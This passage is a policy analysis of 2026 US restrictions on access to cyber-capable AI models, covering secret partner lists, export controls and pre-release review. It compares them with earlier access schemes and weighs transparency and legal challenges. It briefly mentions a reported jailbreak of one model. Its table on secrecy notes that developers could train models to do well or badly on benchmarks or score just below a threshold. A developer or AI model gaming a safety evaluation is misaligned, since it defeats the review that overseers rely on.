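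OpenRouter's users are also unusual, because open-weight models already had 69.1% of the traffic that Tunguz could classify before the ban. American businesses in general still make little use of Chinese models. Ramp estimates that use from payments to platforms that offer many models, including open and Chinese ones. The share of businesses spending on AI that used such a platform rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, and to 6.4% by August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The share grew by about 0.3 points a month both before and after the restrictions. In June, 96.4% of the businesses on these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were usually adding a supplier rather than replacing one.

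Price explains the steady growth in the use of Chinese models better than the ban does. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies that were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones, and *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) attributes the models' popularity in the United States to affordability and efficiency. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that the volume going to Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August as developers stopped using expensive models for easy tasks. The restrictions were in force for less than four weeks of that period. They may have added to the growth, but the trend was too strong for these data to isolate a small effect.

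### Whether lists favour large firms

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, responded to the June order on the day Trump signed it. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that its review could become a bottleneck "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate". He cited the encryption controls of the 1990s as a precedent.

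The handling of the August framework gave this argument some support. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials briefed selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, partly because they thought secrecy entrenched the largest laboratories. It is unclear how much the large firms knew in advance. Axios reported that three of them had commented on a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. The three may have commented on an early version without seeing the final one. Either way, the large firms knew the contents by the end of the briefing, while companies that were left out had to decide whether to join a scheme they couldn't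 read.

So far, though, the restrictions have fallen on the incumbents. Officials took two Anthropic products off the market and delayed one from OpenAI. The framework reportedly covers only the most capable closed models, which most small developers don't make. Smaller competitors could even gain customers while a leading developer's model is off sale. Elon Musk's xAI rose from about 3% to 4% of businesses on Ramp's index in July, its fastest growth in a year, although no evidence links the increase to the restrictions.

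The argument is stronger for a new company that reaches the frontier. OpenAI could keep technical experts in Washington for weeks, and Anthropic promised the government dedicated teams and computing power. A new company would have to pay for the same staff from a much smaller budget. Anthropic also had older models to sell during the ban, whereas a company with only one model would have had no sales for 19 days. No such company has gone through the process yet, so this is a prediction.

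A list gives approved customers an advantage over those left off it, and the June lists consisted largely of organisations that the developers already knew. This favours established firms, even if officials don't intend it, and the size of the advantage depends on how long the list lasts.

### Whether early review can pay for itself

Supporters of early review can reply that it prevents a more disruptive recall later. Customers had already started using Fable 5 when it was recalled, whereas GPT-5.6 went through review before its public release and nobody had to withdraw it afterwards.

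A review makes commercial sense for a developer if it reduces the chance of a recall by enough to make up for the wait. Suppose a review takes 13 days and cuts the chance of a recall from 20% to 5%. To justify the review, a recall would have to cost at least as much as 87 days of lost sales (13 ÷ 0.15). A recall does more harm per day than a late launch, because it breaks working products and damages trust, but if it lasted 19 days, as the Fable 5 ban did, it would have to do over four times as much harm per day. These probabilities are invented, and a review that catches a serious danger has benefits far beyond the developer's sales. Still, the calculation suggests that developers have little commercial reason to accept a long wait, and good reason to accept a review that runs alongside their own testing, as OpenAI's may have done.

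Officials who review a model may also miss its flaws. A person close to Anthropic said officials approved Fable 5 before its launch. If so, they missed the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found within days.

A credible check may also make cautious customers more willing to buy. Hospitals and foreign governments can't easily test a frontier model themselves, so a trusted examiner's approval could be worth a short delay. The summer's sales don't test this idea well. GPT-5.6 sold strongly after its review and Fable 5 sold weakly after its own, but price more likely explains the difference. The government has also made its approval hard to advertise. It denies granting any, and customers can't read the framework to learn what a reviewed model has passed.

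### Later sales or slower development

The evidence suggests that the June restrictions delayed sales and permanently cost developers a small part of the revenue, but it doesn't show that they slowed development. Anthropic released Opus 5 about three weeks after Fable 5 returned, and OpenAI was selling a much stronger model by September. Neither company appears to have cancelled a project or postponed a training run because of the restrictions. Outsiders can't see work that a laboratory quietly delayed, but a serious setback should have shown up in later releases.

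The August framework reportedly limits employees' use of a model during its 30-day review, which could change this. Suppose a new model lets researchers do in five days what used to take six. If they couldn't use it at all for 30 days, they would fall five days behind, because the model would have let them do the same work in 25. With a new model every ten weeks, that would slow research by about 7%. Limited access would slow research less than a ban, but the delay would recur with every covered model.

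## What earlier restricted-access schemes achieved

The lists of 2026 are too new to show what restricting access does over several years, but some older schemes have a longer record. Microsoft tells chosen security firms about flaws in its software before it releases the patches. The United States limited exports of strong encryption throughout the 1990s. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement have controlled trade in some hacking tools since 2013. American laboratories need federal permission to keep the most dangerous pathogens.

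### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday a month, and attackers then study the patches to learn what flaws they fix. Makers of antivirus software and network filters used to race the attackers to do the same work. Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give these firms a head start (Van Horenbeeck, 2012, *Inside the MAPP program*).

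Members get a technical description of each flaw, instructions for recognising an attack on it, and sometimes proof-of-concept code, which triggers the flaw without doing damage. They use this information to write a signature, a rule that lets their products recognise and block an attack. If a bank spends ten days testing each patch with its own programs before installing it, its antivirus software may be able to stop attacks on the flaw in the meantime.

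Microsoft (2009) reported that Sourcefire, one of the programme's 47 members at the time, had needed about eight hours to reverse-engineer a patch and build a detection, but needed about two with the programme's help. Saving six hours matters when attackers work equally quickly, but the figure covers only one firm and comes from a Microsoft press release. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks the programme prevented.

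The first known leak came in 2012. On 15 March, two days after patching a flaw in Windows, Microsoft learned that code for crashing unpatched computers was public. Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) said the details seemed to match what members had received. In May the company expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement (Microsoft, *MAPP Update*, 2012). The patch was already out when the code appeared, so the leak endangered only people who hadn't installed it.

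Microsoft reportedly investigated two more Chinese members in 2021, after a hacking group linked to the Chinese state broke into email servers around the world. A third suspected leak, in 2025, involved SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A researcher had demonstrated a weakness in it at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft planned to release a patch on 8 July. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft warned members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempted attacks on 7 July. The victims included hospitals and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

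Several security experts concluded that a member had probably passed on the warning, partly because at least three Chinese groups attacked at about the same time. The later attacks could have happened without a leak. heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* describes attacks on 17 July, nine days after the patches came out, and reports that anyone could get round one of those patches by adding a slash to a web address. The attempts on 7 July are harder to explain without a leak, although any hacking group could have learned from the contest that SharePoint had a vulnerability. Microsoft would not tell Reuters how far its investigation had got, and it doesn't seem to have named a culprit since.

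The membership list was a concern even without proof of a leak. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies among about 100 members. Twelve of them also supported a vulnerability database run by China's foreign intelligence service, and ten of those had agreed to report at least 20 flaws a year to it. Since September 2021, China has also required companies to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours of discovery.

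In July 2025 Microsoft reduced what it tells members in any country with such a reporting rule, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These firms now get general information six hours before a patch, without proof-of-concept code. Other members get 24 hours or five days, depending on their record, and a few join a further tier by invitation. Microsoft didn't expel the Chinese firms, and its undated public list still includes at least ten of them. Microsoft also has customers in China whose security software needs the warnings.

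Of the four schemes, MAPP most closely resembles an approved list of AI users, since it gives named organisations a defensive advantage for a limited time. But it is much more open. Firms can apply, Microsoft publishes the conditions for each tier, and the members' names are public, although the company keeps "sole discretion" over who joins. Journalists could therefore compare the names with a Chinese intelligence service's list of partners and find the overlap. Only the government and Anthropic can make that comparison with the annex to Lutnick's letter of June 2026.

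Microsoft also limits the damage from a leak by warning members only shortly before it releases a patch. If a member leaks a 24-hour warning, attackers get at most a day's head start on the patch. The organisations with Mythos 5 have had it for months, so a leak from one of them could help an attacker far more.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possibilities, so longer keys are harder to guess. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 ordinary workstations. Americans could meanwhile use browsers with 128-bit keys, which nobody could find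 by trying every possibility.

US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Officials wanted to preserve the NSA's ability to read foreign communications, and they argued that controls could work because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. They also made exceptions for particular customers, and from 1997 Netscape and Microsoft could sell an export browser that switched to 128-bit keys when it connected to an approved bank. The same product therefore gave weak protection to the public and strong protection to approved banks, much as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later shared one underlying model.

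The controls were worthwhile only if they slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, and they became less effective at this over time. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it soon reached users overseas. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 less than two years earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey, but the products it lists were real.

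Advisers to the Commerce Department gave the example of Brokat, a German company that won half of Europe's internet banking market. It began by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, then sold them other software. By 1998 encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue. The advisers feared that the United States would lose its lead in electronic commerce generally. The United States kept its lead, and Brokat became insolvent in 2001. But the government had relaxed the export controls by then, so nobody knows how much harm a longer restriction would have done.

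The number of foreign encryption products is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. A 1997 count found 1,619 products, 41% of them foreign. In 2016, long after the controls were relaxed, Schneier's *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* found 865, two-thirds of them foreign. The two counts used different methods, but if the controls had been the main reason for developing encryption abroad, the foreign share would probably have fallen after they were relaxed. Foreign programmers would probably have written much of this software anyway, which is an even worse problem for a government that wants to keep strong encryption from foreigners.

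The export browsers were used all over the world, and their weak keys may have let the NSA read a great deal of traffic for several years. The agency hasn't published what it gained, so outsiders can't measure this benefit.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, but that export controls on encryption may have discouraged companies from improving the security of their products. Buyers couldn't test how strong a product was, so some chose foreign encryption that was no better than the American equivalent. Learn Export Compliance's *Guide to New U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (2002) noted that the rules had changed about every eight months since December 1996 and called them "overwhelmingly confusing and ambiguous".

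In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption for telephone calls. The chip used a classified method, and the government would keep a copy of each key so that investigators could listen in. Companies did not have to use it, but the government planned to buy so many devices that others would adopt it too. A panel of outside experts examined the method and found no significant weakness. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) describes how, in 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in a part of the design outside that method. A classified test of an AI model could miss something in the same way, because fewer people can point out what it leaves untested.

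In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most commercial encryption, of any strength, after a one-time review. But the weak export-grade versions stayed in web software because nobody had made removing them a priority. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. Many sites, including the NSA's, still agreed to provide it, and flawed browsers accepted the weak key they sent back. The researchers could break such a key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers used one key for days or weeks, so an attacker who broke it could intercept many visitors' connections. A second such attack, Logjam, followed in May. Both were demonstrations, and no criminal use is on record, but encryption weakened for foreign users had put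 Americans at risk.

### Controls on intrusion software

By 2013, European companies such as Hacking Team, in Milan, were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 countries at the time, agree on lists of sensitive goods and control their export under their own laws. In December 2013 they added to these lists tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and the know-how for developing it. Software met the definition if it avoided detection or defeated a computer's protections, and also extracted data, changed data, or made a program follow outside instructions.

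An exploit written to test a patch can make a program follow outside instructions, as many exploits are designed to do. The negotiators had exempted the intrusion software itself, but a detailed explanation of how to write it could still count as controlled know-how. Defenders often exchange such explanations. If an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's product, the company may need to see exactly how an attack works before it can write a patch.

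The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version of the rule in May 2015. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally refuse one for anything that included or supported zero-day exploits. Sharing controlled technology with foreign colleagues inside the United States would also require a licence, under the same deemed-export rule that caused Anthropic a lot of trouble in 2026. The bureau received more than 200 comments, mostly critical. Google warned that it might need thousands, or even tens of thousands, of licences for its normal security work. Attackers wouldn't apply for licences, so the delays would mainly affect people trying to fix flaws.

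Some of this harm had already begun abroad. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as a sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it couldn't be sure how Japan's version of the rules applied to the exploits contestants would bring. Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws to the manufacturers.

Export controls did little to stop Hacking Team. Italy gave the company a general export licence in 2015 and withdrew it in 2016, after intruders had published its internal files in July 2015. The files showed sales to governments including Sudan's. They also contained unpatched exploits, one of which criminals were using within days. A licence determined only whom Hacking Team could sell to and did not protect the company from intruders. An approved user of an AI model presents the same risk if it stores exploits it has requested from the model.

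The American government withdrew its proposal and returned to negotiations with the other members. Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability specialist who later criticised Gold Eagle's staffing, helped its delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The bureau published a narrower rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. Its main feature is an exception that lets companies send most controlled cybersecurity tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception is much narrower for foreign government customers and for users in countries such as China, and exporters can't use it if they know the recipient plans to break into systems without permission. Microsoft objected that researchers often can't tell whether a foreign collaborator is acting for a government, but the bureau kept the restriction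 on government customers.

These controls cover nearly the same activity as the 2026 restrictions, and they show how hard it is to separate attack tools from defence tools by describing what the tools do. The 2021 rule relies much more on who receives a tool and why. The American rule came almost eight years after the agreement, whereas Lutnick's letter took effect the day he sent it. An eight-year delay would be far too long for AI models that go out of date in months. But the bureau learned how much damage its first proposal would do because it published a draft and asked for comments.

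The 2021 rule might not cover a model like Mythos. Its software controls apply to tools "specially designed" or modified for intrusion, and Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. A model with extra hacking training, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, would fit that wording better.

### The register of dangerous pathogens

In 1995 an American with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Congress responded with rules on shipping dangerous organisms. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress also required laboratories to register before they could possess such organisms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program.

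The government publishes the list of roughly 60 controlled organisms and toxins and the conditions for working with them. A laboratory must show that it has suitable buildings, security and procedures. Inspectors visit before it registers and regularly afterwards, sometimes without warning. The Federal Bureau of Investigation checks everyone who will have access against disqualifications set out in law, such as a serious criminal conviction. Registrations and personal approvals last up to three years. A laboratory that officials refuse or suspend has 30 days to appeal in writing, and a person who fails the check has longer.

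A little over 200 organisations are on the register, about as many as had access to Mythos in early June 2026. However, officials approve people individually under the register, while Lutnick's letter covered all the foreign employees of each listed company. Officials also check whether an applicant can be trusted with an organism, without having to compare how much each applicant deserves access, so a refused applicant can dispute specific facts.

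Nobody can say how many attacks the register has prevented, because biological attacks are rare with or without it. Its accident record is mixed. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that a registered Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade, believing that it had killed the spores. Inspectors hadn't caught the fault in its method. Vetting also can't rule out a malicious insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had legitimate access to the spores. He died before trial, and a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone didn't settle the matter. The stricter personal checks came after the letters, but a scientist with a clean record could still pass them.

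Research became more expensive after the new laws. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the change. More researchers entered the field, helped by a large increase in funding, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research money. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because a sudden rise in funding usually buys less research per dollar. Both agencies that run the register also have laboratories on it, a conflict of interest that the Government Accountability Office criticised in 2017. The NSA is in a similar position with AI models, because it helps to judge them and also wants to use them.

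### Leaks, substitutes, burdens and appeals

| Scheme | Leaks | Foreign substitutes | Burden on defenders | How to challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's early warnings | One member expelled in 2012; suspicions in 2021 and 2025 | Attackers can study the patch once it is out | Low | Published conditions, but Microsoft has the final say |
| Encryption controls | None by an approved user in these examples; Zimmermann released PGP himself | At least 805 products by 1999 | High, since foreign users got weak protection | Public rules, licence applications and lawsuits |
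| Intrusion-software controls | Intruders stole Hacking Team's exploits | Suppliers in countries outside the arrangement | High in the 2015 proposal, lower since 2021 | Public comment and licence applications |
| Pathogen register | Accidental shipments of live anthrax | Foreign laboratories, and nature for most organisms | High for about 200 organisations, none for most people | Written appeal |

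Approved organisations leaked or lost control of something in every scheme except the encryption controls, where software spread because people such as Zimmermann published it themselves. A government that draws up a list should therefore plan for leaks, as Microsoft did by shortening its warnings. The other differences between the schemes depend mostly on how many people have a legitimate use for the restricted thing. Few people need live anthrax, so the government can inspect each laboratory that does. Nearly everyone who uses the internet needs encryption, so weakening it harmed the public, and foreign companies had a large market to serve.

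A frontier model is closer to encryption in this respect. Millions of people want it for ordinary work, and an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on simulated attacks within five months. A scheme like the pathogen register would suit the most permissive versions better, because far fewer people need a model that writes exploits. This supports restricting hacking functions while selling the rest of the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. It counts against the June 2026 restriction, which kept GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheap general-purpose model, from almost everyone.

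### Why a hosted model is easier to take back

Microsoft can't take back the details of a flaw once it has sent them to members. A published encryption method can't be withdrawn either, and someone who steals a few bacteria can grow more. An approved user of a hosted AI model, however, receives only its answers. The developer can record every request and cut off access quickly, as Anthropic did for everyone on 12 June 2026.

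The records also make it easier to find out who is responsible. With a hosted model, the developer can see which account asked for a particular exploit. Microsoft's warnings, by contrast, went to about 100 firms, and an outsider who sees leaked details can't tell which firm leaked them. In 2012, Microsoft took about two months to expel a member.

The SharePoint attacks show that it matters who hosts the software, because they worked only against servers that customers ran themselves. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), the flaws didn't affect SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts. Customers who ran their own servers each had to install the fix.

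This makes approving too many users of a hosted model less risky than exporting encryption too freely was, because the developer can correct a bad choice. Officials could start with a wider list and remove members who misuse their access. But the developer can't recall an answer the model has already given, so a working exploit in a customer's files is as hard to control as Microsoft's proof-of-concept code. Records help only if the developer keeps them, reads them and knows who is behind the account.

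The advantage also comes from hosting the model and monitoring its use, which does not require a list. Anthropic monitors public users of Fable 5 as well as approved users of Mythos 5. The advantage ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, which are then as hard to withdraw as PGP was in the 1990s.

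## Whether a secret list can be held to account

A company that wants early access to a restricted AI model has no published conditions to read and no known way to appeal. The Information reported in September that companies were eager to join the "trusted partner" programme, but people outside the administration couldn't tell how to get in. By comparison, a laboratory that the US government bars from keeping anthrax can read the conditions it failed to meet and has 30 days to appeal.

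### What outsiders cannot learn

| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are restricted? | The June order bases coverage on a cyber benchmark | The tasks, the threshold and each model's score |
| How do officials choose partners? | The names come from customer lists that developers submit | Any criteria for choosing among them |
| Who is on the lists? | More than 100 US institutions had Mythos 5 in late June, and about 20 companies had GPT-5.6 | The full membership, then or now |
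| Why is a company missing? | Nothing | Whether officials rejected it or never considered it |
| How can a company apply or appeal? | Nothing | Whether any procedure exists |

The August framework may resolve some of these questions, since Axios expected it to cover which trusted partners would get early access. But the June order doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, and Axios reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details.

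A company that isn't on a secret list can't tell why. Officials may have objected to it, the developer may never have submitted the company's name, or its turn may not have come yet. The company would need to answer the objection in the first case, persuade the developer in the second, and wait in the third.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* reports that the law firm A&O Shearman noticed the order had no criteria for trusted partners and urged companies to approach the agencies "proactively". This is sensible advice for a client, but if many companies follow it, places on a list may go to those with the best lobbyists instead of those with the most important systems to protect.

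The government may also have become less open about its testing. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a June report in The Wall Street Journal that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI later published results for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so any halt was only partial.

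### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that it works as a permit requirement without being called one in law. He says officials now set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one.

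Conner's organisation opposes this president on most things, but people on the right have reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, argues that the June order really set up an involuntary system for approving models in advance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expected "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, was milder in the institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, crediting the order with rejecting formal licensing but noting the government's growing role in selecting partners.

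A permit system needs someone who can refuse permission and a penalty for going ahead without it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on 12 June provided both. OpenAI faced no legal penalty over GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. When Altman announced the limited preview, he called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning to launch to everyone. The evidence is much thinner after July. Astra reached the public within days, and no public record shows officials refusing a customer or delaying a release in the autumn. Conner's label therefore fits June well, but it is unclear whether it fits the months since.

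Tillipman, who specialises in government contracts, describes how a voluntary scheme could become compulsory without another letter from Commerce. An agency buying an AI system might start by giving extra credit to bidders whose models have been through the government's review. Once most bidders' models have been reviewed, the agency could make review a requirement. The winning bidder would then put the same condition in its contracts with suppliers, so the requirement would also apply to AI developers that don't sell directly to the government.

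FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, developed similarly. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and eventually became law. But FedRAMP's standards are public, while the AI benchmark is classified. A company that lost a contract because of the benchmark could challenge the agency's published reasons for its choice, but perhaps not the benchmark itself. This is a prediction, and Tillipman gives no example of an agency that has used the AI review this way.

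The Just Security essay warns that because the June order sets no end date for early access, a developer and the government could limit a model to their chosen partners indefinitely. It suggests that both might want to, since the White House would control a valuable resource and the developer would get official protection from smaller rivals.

That hasn't happened with general-purpose models. The GPT-5.6 preview ended within two weeks. The warning applies better to models with few cyber safeguards, which have been restricted since April with no end date. But Anthropic chose that restriction itself and has since widened access, so officials don't seem to be the main reason it has lasted.

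### Favouritism and retaliation

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the June order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how models and partners would be chosen. He said that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" and could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, like Anthropic. O'Brien reported his comments in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), on the day of the signing. Ten days later Commerce acted against Anthropic, though under export law rather than the NSA powers Londoño had in mind.

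People who fear retaliation usually point to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found this to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). By June a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's technology, but the administration was still fighting the case in August.

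The ruling is good evidence that this administration has been willing to misuse its power against Anthropic, but it doesn't show why a different department acted in June. The Brennan Center notes that the administration's allies deny any connection. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks traced the extra scrutiny to the company's own warnings, saying its chief executive had come to Washington in April and basically announced that he had built a cyber weapon (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

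OpenAI's treatment gives the official explanation some support, because the government held back OpenAI's model within two weeks of acting against Anthropic. But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order with criminal penalties. That difference could be due to hostility toward Anthropic, or to the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported jailbreak while GPT-5.6 had not yet come out.

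Published rules would make these explanations easier to tell apart. If the rules had required any developer to withdraw a model within a day of a confirmed jailbreak, anyone could have asked whether the finding about Fable 5 met that test and whether officials had enforced the rule against other companies. Without rules, neither critics nor officials can prove whether there was retaliation.

Conner gives two hypothetical examples of favouritism. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and leave out the Democrats. Or the president could hold up one company's model and let through one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Nothing suggests that either has happened. Both would be difficult to hide if the government published its decisions, but outsiders might never learn of them under the present system. Conner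 also concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### The legal objections

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a draft of a binding rule and invite comments, and it lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Officials wrote the August framework without inviting public comment. Because the framework is voluntary on paper, they can argue that it isn't a binding rule. Export controls are binding, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the procedure act's provisions on public comment and court review. A company missing from the list attached to Lutnick's letter of 26 June would therefore have had to sue on other grounds, such as the Constitution.

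Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. The doctrine would be a serious obstacle to a compulsory licence that rested on the president's order alone, but it is harder to use against a request that a company was free to refuse.

Because the arrangement is voluntary, it is hard to find someone both able and willing to sue. Federal courts hear cases only from people or companies harmed by the action they are challenging. A developer could easily show harm, but it may be reluctant to sue the government, which is a major customer and can restrict its next model. An excluded customer might be more willing, but the developer formally decides whom to supply, so the customer would have to show that officials were behind the refusal. The government and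 the developer would hold the evidence for that.

The free-speech objection is that people use language models to write, so requiring official permission to use one resembles a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the most important legal questions about AI come from the First Amendment. He expects a hard fight because of the national security claims, and he asks who besides the laboratories could bring a case.

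How far the First Amendment applies is uncertain. It probably protects text that a person writes with a model's help, but it may not protect the model's weights, and a court might treat a working exploit more as a tool than as speech. Courts have also accepted some systems of advance approval, but in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a state's film-licensing system because it didn't guarantee a quick decision and prompt court review. If judges treated access to a model as speech, an approved list with no deadlines or appeals would probably fail the same test.

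When Trump signed the order, the White House said that overseeing all new models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", O'Brien reported. Conner worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model writes as a condition of its release, and he points to the president's earlier order against "woke AI". There is no evidence of such a demand, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not disclosed the "many changes" it made after talking to the government about GPT-5.6.

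### How secrecy affects security

Mistakes in choosing members leave some systems less protected, even if no one was treated unfairly. For example, a small company might make the control software for a third of the country's water plants, but officials never hear of it because it isn't a significant customer of any AI developer. If the government published its criteria, the company could point out that it met them. At present, it might not know that officials were choosing partners for a new model, and the plants could remain less protected for as long as the list was in use.

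Secrecy also makes it risky to prepare for approval. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a water utility would need to spend $50,000 on separate computers, background checks and a trained engineer to use a restricted model safely. If it has a one-in-five chance of approval and the spending is useless without it, preparing makes sense only if access is worth more than $250,000 (50,000 ÷ 0.2). If published rules assured the utility of approval once it had prepared, that threshold would fall to $50,000, and a utility that could never qualify would know not to spend the money. In practice, better security is worth something even without the model. Companies do complain about the uncertainty. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said after the June restrictions that there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS.

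It is less clear whether secrecy makes unfit members harder to find. Officials have intelligence that outsiders lack, and they reportedly used it to object to a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos. But outsiders can also help, as journalists did by checking Microsoft's public list of security partners. An engineer who knew her former employer ignored its security rules would be more likely to warn the government if she knew the firm had access to a restricted model.

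A public list would also tell attackers which companies to break into. It would therefore make the scheme safer only if outsiders reported more problems than the list created, and no published evidence settles whether they would.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have said little to defend the secrecy, and the White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. It has mostly argued publicly that the arrangement is harmless. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that provides "secure early access for trusted partners", and notes that the order authorises no mandatory licence. Officials have also denied that they approve releases.

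If participation really is voluntary, that is a reason to publish the framework. In August, people in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. A strong new model from one of them could then reach the public without review.

Speed is a better argument. If officials think a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals next week, they can't wait for public comments. But they could still publish the rules afterwards. By early December the framework had been finished for four months, which is a long time to keep it secret on grounds of urgency.

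The other argument is that publication would help attackers. That depends on what the government publishes:

| What the government keeps secret | How publishing it could do harm | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Attackers could copy the methods, and developers could train a model to do well or badly on them | Strong |
| Threshold | A developer could adjust a model to score just below it | Moderate |
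| Members' names | Attackers would know whose accounts to steal | Moderate |
| Reasons for a refusal | They could reveal what an intelligence agency knows | Strong in some cases |
| Criteria for choosing members | A dishonest company could tailor its application | Weak |
| How to apply and appeal | No obvious harm | Very weak |

Tillipman similarly accepts confidential tests, because developers would game public ones almost immediately. She objects when the standard is also confidential and this leaves a company with no meaningful way to challenge a designation that affects its business.

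The hardest question is whether to publish members' names. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing's launch partners in April, so some names are already public, but a complete and current list would still help a hacker. Anyone can read the pathogen register's conditions, but federal law bars the agencies that run it from releasing the names of registered laboratories under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials could likewise publish the rules for trusted partners and give the names only to members of Congress or an inspector.

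The case for keeping the selection criteria secret seems much weaker. A foreign spy might learn from them what kind of company to infiltrate, but could already guess that large banks and software makers would be on the list. Anthropic publishes detailed requirements for its access tiers, and some of those tiers allow work as dangerous as anything the June lists covered. An applicant can lie about meeting a published requirement, but officials can check. When a refusal rests on secret information, officials could still tell the company which condition it failed without revealing how they know.

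### What oversight has produced

| Date in 2026 | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
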